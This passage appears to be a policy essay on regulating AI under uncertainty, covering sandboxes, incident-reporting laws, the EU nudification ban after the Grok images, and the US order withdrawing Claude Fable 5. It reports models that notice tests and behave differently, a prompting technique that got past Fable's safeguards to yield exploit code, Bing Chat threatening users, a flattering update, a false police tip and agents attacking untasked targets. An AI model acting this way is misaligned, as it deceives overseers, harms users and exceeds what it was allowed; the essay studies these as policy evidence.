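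Testing before release may also be getting harder. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Anthropic had met this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, which often remarked that it was in a test during staged scenarios about blackmail and murder, according to a system card passage quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation.

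### The evidence dilemma

Governments must therefore choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late, which the safety report calls an evidence dilemma. This is Collingridge's dilemma with a product that grows faster and keeps changing. Acting early is also risky, because a rule written for last year's models may address the wrong problem and be hard to remove.

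Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, give cyberattacks as an example of a risk that is hard to estimate. Officials may know that AI can help with some kinds of attack without being able to estimate how many more attacks there will be, or how bad. They then can't reliably assess the risk in the usual way, by multiplying its probability by its severity.

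The longer a government waits to act on a harm from AI, the more firms may be using the technology. Régis and colleagues cite figures from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, showing that 8.7 percent of firms used AI in 2023 and 20.2 percent in 2025. A government that spotted a harm in 2023 and took two years to act would have found more than twice the share of firms using AI.

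## What have permissive AI rules caught so far?

Most AI products can still go on sale without anyone's approval. Governments have added safeguards, mostly of kinds they had already tried in finance, investment and consumer products. Few of these rules are more than two years old, so they have had little time to catch slow harms, but their designs and early results give some idea of which harms they could catch.

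### Sandboxes for AI

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was August 2026. On 29 June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to an amendment that moved the deadline to August 2027, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

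In these sandboxes, the regulator gives advice and will not fine firms under the Act if they follow an agreed plan in good faith, though they remain liable for any damage they cause. The regulator can stop a test if nobody can reduce a serious risk. Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk AI systems in 2025, and later published guides to help other firms comply with the Act. The guides are useful, but like most of what fintech sandboxes produced, they are about how to apply rules to firms.

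The sandbox recommendation that member states agreed on in December 2026 covers every field, not just AI. The Brussels Times reports that it calls for procedures to end experiments that could cause harm, and includes guidance on collecting and analysing results. Britain's fintech sandbox never published data on how customers fared, so better records would be an improvement. But the recommendation is not binding, and Divissenko sees the proposal behind it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation, which is a different goal from finding harms.

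US Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would let AI companies ask for a two-year waiver from federal rules and renew it for up to ten years in total. If an agency refused, the White House science office could overrule it. Companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. Ten years is long enough for many slow harms to appear, but a successful product could reach most of the country in that time while exempt from the waived rules.

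Britain's medicines regulator, which also oversees medical devices, has published more about what it learned. It opened a sandbox called the AI Airlock in 2024 and reported on the first four products in October 2025. One was a Philips system that drafts summaries of radiology reports. Another, from the company Newton's Tree, monitors how well other AI tools perform in hospitals. The regulator used the pilot to examine how to test for invented statements in generated text, how to explain a prediction to a doctor, and how to detect when a product's performance declines after hospitals start using it.

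Much of the Airlock's work used simulated cases or existing records, so it could reveal gaps in testing methods without putting patients at risk. However, it could not show how patients fare over several years. Its work on monitoring products for declining performance is still the most promising for detecting late harms, because hospitals could continue the monitoring for as long as they use a product.

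### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah law lets companies ask the state to relax particular rules while they test AI. In October 2026, Utah allowed Nolla Health's software to write patients' first prescriptions for acne creams and gels without a doctor's visit. The pilot will last a year (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Patients pay at least $4.99 a month, and doctors review the software's work in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

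The 3/p rule gives the error rates that each stage can exclude with 95 percent confidence if the doctors find no errors.

| Patients | What doctors do | Error rates excluded |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription | Above about 3 percent |
| 101st to 500th | Review every decision afterwards | Above about 0.6 percent, counting all 500 |
| After the 500th | Check a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

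A true error rate just under 0.6 percent would still mean almost 600 wrong prescriptions among 100,000 patients. Doctors could easily miss half the errors, since a doctor who has just approved ninety good prescriptions may read the next one less carefully. In that case, finding no errors among 500 patients would rule out only error rates above about 1.2 percent.

Suppose doctors check 20 prescriptions a week in the last stage. Over 50 weeks they would check 1,000, and if they found no errors and the software stayed the same, they could rule out error rates above about 0.3 percent. But a single week's sample with no errors rules out only rates above about 15 percent. If a software update caused errors in 5 percent of prescriptions, the doctors would have a 64 percent chance of seeing one in the first week and a 95 percent chance within three weeks. At 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 150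 patients would have received a faulty prescription by the end of the third week.

Acne is a sensible place to start, because most mistakes are minor and patients can stop using a cream. But a doctor who checks the software's prescriptions doesn't see what happens to the patients. In 2014 the FDA warned that some acne products sold without prescription can cause rare but severe allergic reactions, after receiving 131 reports over more than four decades. A prescription that led to such a reaction could look correct. Heavy use of antibiotic creams can also breed resistant bacteria, which a doctor couldn't detect from any single prescription. To detect either problem, Utah would have to follow patients after treatment and compare them with patients who saw a doctor.

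Utah also added pilots for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Refills can involve drugs much stronger than acne treatments. An error rate acceptable for a face cream may be far too high for a blood thinner, so 500 reviewed cases would be less reassuring for refills.

### The first addition to Europe's list of banned AI

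The EU's AI Act has a negative list that originally banned eight practices, including scoring people on their social behaviour and using AI to infer workers' emotions, with narrow exceptions. These bans have applied since February 2025. The European Commission must consider every year whether the list needs changing, but any addition has to go through the full legislative process.

The first addition followed a scandal over Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's output that it had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

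X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and announced broader restrictions five days later. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under a separate law on online platforms.

The Commission had already proposed an amendment to the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to simplify and postpone some of the Act's duties. In March 2026, the European Parliament and the member states each added a ban on "nudification" to their versions, and they agreed on a common text in May. The ban covers AI made to produce sexual images of children, or of people without their consent, and AI sold without reasonable safeguards against such use.

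| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | The app DeepNude offers fake nude images of women |
| October 2020 | Researchers find fake nudes of more than 100,000 women shared on Telegram |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act without a ban |
| December 2025 | The wave of Grok images begins |
| March 2026 | Parliament and member states add a ban to the pending amendment |
| July 2026 | The amendment becomes law |
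| 2 December 2026 | The ban begins to apply |

The EU went from scandal to ban in eleven months, which is quick compared with the more than three years it took to pass the original Act. This was partly luck, because lawmakers could attach the ban to a bill already in progress. Otherwise, the Commission would have had to draft a new proposal.

The response lag grows to about six years if we count from October 2020, when the researchers published their evidence about Telegram. The drafters of the AI Act could have known about nudification before they wrote the first version of the list, so a lack of foresight does not explain why they left it out. They required labels on deepfakes, but a label does little for a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her.

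The European ban also came too late for the people in the Grok images. Most of the images were made within a few weeks, and nobody can retrieve every copy. X's restrictions and the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia came much sooner than the ban. The ban may prevent a similar wave, especially by forcing makers of general-purpose AI to build in safeguards, but it has applied for only a few days.

### A Chinese proposal for permits

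Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led by Zhou Hui, have proposed a model law, first published in August 2023, that would have a national AI office keep a negative list of risky kinds of AI. Companies would need a permit to develop or offer anything on the list, but would only have to register other AI. The office could update the list without new legislation.

Other Chinese scholars doubt that China should adopt a general scheme. Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University, has argued that the risks of AI depend on the setting and that the law should deal with them field by field. His argument works well for a program that reads X-rays, which health officials can regulate as a medical device, but less well for a single model that people use for medicine, law and programming.

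A list of risky uses is similarly hard to apply to general-purpose models. If officials list only the uses, a developer can release a model without a permit and leave users to discover the dangerous ones. Listing the models instead would also delay harmless uses. A rival draft from 2024, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, would place extra duties on "critical" AI, including large models above certain thresholds. One threshold is based on how widely people use the model, so the duties would apply to a product as its use grows, even if nobody had thought it dangerous at launch. Neither draft has become law.

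### Duties to report incidents

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading American developers have signed, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health. Until August 2026, the Commission did not have the power to fine developers who broke the rules on these models.

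California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

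Most of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably fall below California's threshold. Its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police injured nobody and, as far as anyone knows, neither did the break-ins during security tests. The suicides that families blame on chatbots do not easily fit California's definition either, because it concerns catastrophes and loss of control. The European rules are broader and cover even a single death to which an AI system contributed indirectly, but the developer usually has to judge first whether its model contributed.

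The public has learned almost nothing from these reports. California keeps them confidential, and its emergency services office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. The EU does not require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives. By contrast, NHTSA publishes data from car makers' crash reports, so outside researchers can look for patterns.

Most of what people know about recent incidents therefore comes from lawsuits and companies' own accounts. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient." He called for mandatory reports, power to investigate serious incidents, and more information about how companies use models internally. Europe and California already require reports, but only for incidents that their laws define as serious. Investigators could check companies' accounts,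 as California officials did when Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

Even an excellent incident-reporting system would miss many late harms, because someone has to notice an event before reporting it. A person who slowly becomes more isolated over two years of talking to a chatbot may never have an incident to report.

### How Washington withdrew two models

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing officials to design a voluntary framework for testing such models.

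Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

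On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for work on cyber defence. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable that got around its safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

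Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

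On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it disappeared.

This was by far the fastest case. The government acted three days after launch, and the product was unavailable within five hours of the letter. ByteDance, by contrast, kept TikTok's American business for more than five years after the first order to sell. Anthropic could shut off access centrally because it runs its models on servers it controls or rents. The same order would have had little effect on a model that people had already downloaded.

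Whether the government caught a real danger is much less certain. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same code, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If so, withdrawing Fable took away only what attackers could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but other researchers could repeat the comparison. The government gave no details of its concern in the letter, so outsiders cannot evaluate its case.

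The withdrawal led to a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Officials could argue that a short, reversible suspension was a reasonable response to weak evidence about a very capable model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that the same standard would stop almost every new release, because no developer can prevent all such workarounds. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

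The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used a rule that lets it confidentially tell a single company that it needs an export licence. But a person who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train a copy, but according to the essay, this possibility probably doesn't make ordinary use an export. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

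### Why critics call it licensing

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the policy analyst Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets early access, and can influence when everyone else gets the model. Developers can decline to take part, but they have seen a competitor lose its best product in an afternoon, so a cautious company will get the government's agreement before it launches. When the Commerce Department lifted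 the controls on Anthropic, it reserved the right to reimpose them, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

Commentators on the right reached much the same conclusion as the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and frequent critic of the president. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the programme as involuntary preapproval in practice, and AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* called it "an ad hoc licensing regime."

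Their description is persuasive for the few most capable models, since a developer that ignores the government risks losing its product. Most other AI products are unaffected. But the arrangement lacks much of what makes drug licensing useful. A drug company knows what evidence the FDA expects and can challenge a refusal. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says the public does not know which models the framework covers, or whether developers may share them with other governments.

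Secrecy may be necessary for the hacking tests, because a published test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the framework has caught anything unless officials disclose how many models they have examined, what they found and how often they asked for a delay.

The framework also covers only one kind of danger. A test of hacking ability might stop a model that could break into a power company, but it would not have detected the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 update or the false tip to the police.

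## Which lessons carry over to general-purpose AI?

Most AI rules are too new for anyone to know how well they handle harms that appear late, so older products offer better evidence. The table lists the main cases in order of launch.

| Case | Launch | First credible warning | Main action | Who noticed first | Could people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, United States | Late 1800s | 1930 | Dust limit 1971, ban 2024 | British government researchers | No |
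| PFOA and PFOS, United States | About 1950 | About 2000 | Water limits 2024 | The makers' own scientists | No |
| Vioxx | 1999 | 2000 | Withdrawal 2004 | The maker's own trial | No |
| ASR hip, worldwide | 2003 | 2006 | Recall 2010 | Australia's hip registry | Partly |
| E-cigarettes, China | 2004 | 2009 | Licensing 2021 | An American regulator's laboratory | Partly |
| Peer-to-peer lending, China | 2007 | 2011 | Main rules 2016 | The banking regulator | Mostly not |
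| Instagram, Australia | 2010 | 2017 (disputed) | Age limit 2025 | Academic psychologists | Unclear |
| App loans, Kenya | 2012 | 2018 | Licensing 2022 | Survey researchers | Partly |
| Buy now, pay later, Britain | 2010s | 2021 | Licensing 2026 | A reviewer for the regulator | Mostly |
| Tesla Autopilot | 2015 | 2017 | Recall 2023 | Federal crash investigators | Not the deaths |
| Uber test cars, Arizona | 2016 | March 2018 | Suspension, March 2018 | Everyone, after a fatal crash | No |
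| AI "nudification", Europe | 2019 | 2020 | Ban 2026 | Independent researchers | No |
| Cruise robotaxis, California | 2022 | October 2023 | Suspension, October 2023 | State officials, after a crash | Partly |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Export order, June 2026 | Researchers at Amazon | No known harm |

In 11 of these 14 cases, about four years or more passed between the first credible warning and the main action. In the other three, the gap was less than a month. In at least seven of the slow cases, the response lag was longer than the detection lag. In the slow cases, whoever noticed the harm first usually couldn't order a change, or had a commercial reason not to make one.

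The table over-represents famous failures, because few people write about a fault that a regulator fixes in a product's second month. It therefore cannot show how often permissive regimes fail. Downing's study avoided this problem by following every new medicine approved over ten years, but nobody has done the same for products that needed no approval. The table also leaves out harms that nobody has discovered yet, which may have the longest lags.

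### What went with earlier action

Independent data helped people notice harms sooner. Australia's registry reported that DePuy's hip implant was failing three years before its British counterpart did. DuPont and 3M kept the evidence on PFAS to themselves, and the public learned little for about fifty years. But independent data did not ensure that anyone acted, and DePuy kept selling its hip for four years after the Australian registry's first report.

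Mandatory reporting also helped when officials could check the reports, as they did with Cruise's video. It failed with DuPont, because nobody outside the company could tell that anything was missing.

The clearest difference between the fast and slow cases is what officials had to prove. Arizona, California and the US Commerce Department each stopped a product without showing that it was dangerous in general. The EPA spent ten years trying to prove its case on asbestos and lost in court. Requiring approval before sale does not guarantee that officials can act easily afterward, because the FDA could not even order a label change once Vioxx was on the market.

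Officials also moved sooner when they could easily reverse their decision. The two suspensions affected a few hundred cars, and the government lifted its order against Fable after 18 days. By contrast, two presidents hesitated to shut down TikTok, which had many millions of users by the time of the first order.

Nobody can separate these influences with 14 hand-picked cases. The car crashes were also unusually visible, so Arizona and California might have acted quickly even with weaker powers.

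### What is easier with AI, and what is harder

AI developers can detect some harms far more easily than drug companies can. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an update would raise this to 0.1 percent. If the company gave the update to 150,000 users chosen at random and kept another 150,000 on the old version, it would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise within a week. Those 300,000 people are less than 0.04 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025. A trial able to detect Vioxx's heart risk would have needed about 6,800 patients for a year.

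The comparison works only if the company decides to look for signs of harm and its software can detect them. It would also miss any harm that doesn't show up in the conversation, as when a user stops seeing friends and never mentions it.

When DePuy recalled its hip implants, it could at least stop surgeons from implanting more of them. Developers can similarly withdraw a hosted model, meaning one that runs on servers they control, but they cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has copied the weights can keep running the model and pass it on.

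The lack of a declared purpose makes monitoring harder. Australia's registry needed to count only one event, a repeat operation, to identify a bad hip implant. No single event would reveal the faults of a model that people use for legal advice, programming and companionship. Lawmakers who write a negative list face the same difficulty.

AI also spreads quickly. The OECD figures in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* imply that the share of firms using AI doubled about every 20 months between 2023 and 2025. A response lag of four years, roughly the shortest among the slow cases, would multiply use by

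2^(48/19.75) ≈ 5.4.

About a fifth of firms already used AI in 2025, so growth will slow before that share increases 5.4-fold, which would exceed 100%. Still, the calculation suggests that a government as slow as most of those in the table would act after most firms had adopted the technology.

The formula can also understate the problem because it assumes that a harmful product starts small. An update to a popular chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, so the developer's own checks in the first hours matter more than anything a government could do later.

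### Staged release with stopping rules

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group, measures agreed signs of harm, and lets more people use it only if those signs stay below a limit. The developer should set this limit, called the stopping rule, beforehand, because a company with a product ready to launch can usually find a reason to discount a bad sign. OpenAI, for example, discounted its testers' doubts about an update that made its model flatter users.

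This design fits the lesson from Gans's model that early users provide information while a cap limits the damage. It should not be very burdensome either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to staged deployment.

However, early users may not resemble later ones. A criminal who has found a way to misuse a model has no reason to reveal it during the trial. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may take a year to develop, and cheating that spreads among thousands of agents may not appear in a small group. Developers could detect some slow harms by keeping a random group of users on the old version for many months, but they replace their models so often that the comparison might end before any harm appeared.

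### Incident reports

Incident reporting fails to catch slow harms. Less obviously, it may also give companies a reason not to look for dangers, since they must report the ones they know about. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a possible design fault in an email, an opposing lawyer may later show it to a jury. If a law requires companies to report only known incidents, their lawyers may think it safest to discourage people from investigating or writing things down.

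Casper and colleagues want developers to document their risk assessments, security and monitoring even if nothing has gone wrong. Regulators would see the full documents and the public redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors, so a company that had avoided looking for problems would appear careless. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined had given courts that power.

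Such records would have been useful in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the chatbot but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could learn little from the incident.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can look for problems that a company has missed or would rather not report. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations may publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

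Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a reason for inviting them. The company's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, he wrote, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Embedded assessors may be the closest thing AI has to Australia's hip registry, but the registry gets its data from hospitals, so DePuy could not cut it off. METR needs the companies it assesses to give it access, and David Sacks, a science adviser to President Trump, has questioned its independence (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

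Even a fully independent assessor cannot make a company act. Upstart's monitor could not get the company to agree on a fairer lending model, and America's crash investigators warned about Autopilot six years before the recall. Assessors are likely to shorten the detection lag, but they will shorten the response lag only if someone with legal power acts on their reports.

### A power to call in released models

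A call-in power for AI models could draw on the investment cases. The authority should be able to impose temporary limits during a review, as CFIUS reportedly did with Grindr's data. Any deadline should run from the day officials learn of the danger, because when they first heard of the model it may have been harmless. The law could also allow a new review whenever a model passes a certain number of users or gains a new ability, such as controlling people's computers.

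Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial release. He asks for a well-defined administrative process, which was missing when the government forced his company to withdraw Fable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature. He still prefers government control to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own products.

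Published weights are the main difficulty, because no order can retrieve the copies. To prevent harm from such a model, officials have to act before publication, which turns the call-in power into a permission-first rule for that type of release. Supporters of a permissive default would object that this puts the heaviest burden on the developers who share their work most freely.

### Rules that expire or face review

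A rule about AI can become outdated within a year or two. An article in Lawfare warned that many American bills treat AI as a static technology, so their definitions may not cover later models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI can change completely in the several years Congress may take to pass a law. He explained that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had therefore concentrated on measures that provide information and keep options open.

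One remedy is planned adaptation, in which a government commits to revising a rule as knowledge improves and funds research to produce that knowledge. *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) found few American programmes that did both. One was the EPA's regulation of fine particles in the air. The agency set its first limits in 1997, Congress funded research into the health effects, and the agency tightened the daily limit in 2006.

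Planned adaptation requires both a scheduled review and the collection of evidence to inform it, but many laws include only the review. If a law expires after three years and nobody has collected data in the meantime, legislators will have the same argument again with no better evidence. An AI law could avoid this by requiring developers to keep comparison groups and share the results before each review.

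Even well-designed reviews can be late. The Clean Air Act requires one every five years, but the EPA's first review of the fine-particle limits took nine. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* cites a finding that 17 percent of federal regulations had been updated only once, and most never had. An expiry date forces a decision, but it also lets a rule's opponents defeat it by blocking renewal. Keeping a rule in force until officials complete a review avoids that risk, though an obsolete rule may then survive for years.

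### Keep the permissive default

Adam Thierer argues that most failures of AI will be mundane and hard to foresee. Because designers constantly adjust their software, he expects them to fix most problems as people use it, and courts and existing agencies to deal with the rest. He still firmly opposes government control over AI development. In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026), he and Nicholas Thielman call a bill in Congress one of the most radical ever proposed.

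Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, takes a similar view. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September, he replied that they were free to slow down themselves. He rejected their requests for an approval process that would take precedence over product liability and for an exemption from competition law, which he said would let them "form a cartel". He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

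Established companies often benefit from rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow. Liability lawsuits have produced evidence that regulators failed to obtain, including DuPont's files on PFOA and much of Meta's research on teenagers.

But lawsuits usually come late, as they did with Instagram. Constantin reports that claims will become easier in the EU from 9 December 2026, when the law will treat software as a product under strict liability and victims will not have to prove that its maker was careless. They will still have to show that the software caused their injury, although courts may presume this in some technically complex cases. Liability also protects poorly against a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

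### Make developers produce evidence

Casper and colleagues worry instead that governments will wait for evidence that nobody has a duty to collect. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For food, an ingredient ban is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence and burden developers much less.

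They propose 15 goals for governments:

- **Institutions and information:** a national AI institute, registration of the most advanced models, and basic facts about each model and its intended uses.
- **Risk:** internal risk assessments, independent assessments, and plans to reduce risks to society.
- **Operation:** monitoring after release, records of security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures, and labels on AI-generated content.
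- **Accountability:** access to the documents, comparison of documents in court, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting.

By one count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these goals as of February 2025, while the United States and Britain had each adopted one by setting up a national institute. Only the EU required developers to report on the effects of their models after release, which is the goal most relevant to late harms. California has since added some requirements.

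A good record so far does not prove that a technology is safe. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. By the exact version of the 3/p rule, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent per flight, at 95 percent confidence.

Casper and colleagues argue that these rules would lead to heavier regulation, as critics might fear, only if the evidence persuaded policymakers to go further. Judging by the table, a more serious problem is that officials often had good evidence and failed to use it. Britain, for example, had accepted the case against unregulated instalment credit more than five years before its new rules took effect.

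### Prepare for harms that nobody can predict

A *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, by three researchers with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, questions whether governments can estimate many of the risks. It distinguishes risk, where people have a reasonable idea of how likely and severe an event is, from uncertainty, where they do not. Under uncertainty, it advises governments to reduce society's weak points, limit how far a harm can spread, and stay able to adapt as they learn more.

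Resilience is one of the few defences that still work after a developer has published a model's weights. A hospital that fears AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, could keep offline copies of its records, separate its networks and practise working on paper. These measures would help whether the attacker used a hosted model, a downloaded one or no AI at all.

Relying on resilience to deal with AI harms revives Wildavsky's idea and has the same main weakness, which is that people must notice a harm before they can respond to it. A hospital notices a cyberattack much sooner than parents notice that a chatbot has slowly replaced their child's friends. Resilience can also shift the burden of preparing for a danger from the developer that created it to hospitals, schools and families.

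### Test first and make developers wait

Amodei has moved towards a permission-first regime for the most capable models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for published safety tests, regular risk reports and independent evaluation. By September, he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His November proposal adds mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, and a power to block models that fail.

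It also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. This is meant to prevent runaway self-improvement, in which each model builds a stronger successor with little human understanding. Customers could still use the new model during the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

The detection lags of recent incidents suggest what such a wait might reveal. A 14-day wait would have been long enough to detect the flattering update, and a 90-day wait would have been long enough to detect the false police tip as well. Neither would have been long enough to detect the break-in that Anthropic found last or the harm to people in distress. Assessors who were looking for trouble might have found the incidents sooner.

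Lifland's team estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Lifland wants longer waits, but would rather pause AI research and seek an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, such waits would total only 12 weeks.

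Another problem with rules that depend on risk assessments is that some risks are hard to measure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a hypothetical law that limits how much risk of extinction a company may create each month. Assessors would have to rely heavily on their own judgement to estimate that risk, whereas the FDA can require a drug trial because doctors agree on how to count heart attacks.

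Amodei wants to keep liability alongside approval. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that companies should remain liable for carelessness even if they have followed every AI law, and that states should stay free to set stricter rules. He and Sacks agree that liability should continue but disagree about whether it is enough.

### The disagreement about facts

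Much of this dispute is about whether people will notice a dangerous model, and be able to undo its effects, before it has done most of its damage. Thierer accepts strict controls on technologies whose harms are catastrophic or irreversible, but thinks almost all AI falls outside that group. Amodei thinks the most advanced models may soon belong in it, because people could use them for biological attacks or lose control of them. The two could therefore accept the same rule but disagree about which products it covers.

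According to Ball, Amodei thought a 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents. He changed his mind after AI began to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had given them.

A second disagreement is over how the evidence will emerge. Thierer expects it to come from ordinary use, followed by lawsuits and repairs. Casper and colleagues expect companies to withhold much of it unless the law requires disclosure. The Mila guide says some of it will not exist until after the harm has occurred.

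Lifland and Amodei agree about the danger but disagree about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei believes good choices can make the risks very small, and that America's lead over China leaves room for a moderate slowdown. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he considers an international agreement necessary.

Embedded assessors could provide some of the missing facts. If they repeatedly find serious behaviour that a company's own staff missed, it will be harder to argue that ordinary use and lawsuits are enough. If they search thoroughly for several years and find only small, reversible faults, Thierer's case will be stronger, though their findings will be weak evidence about much more capable models.
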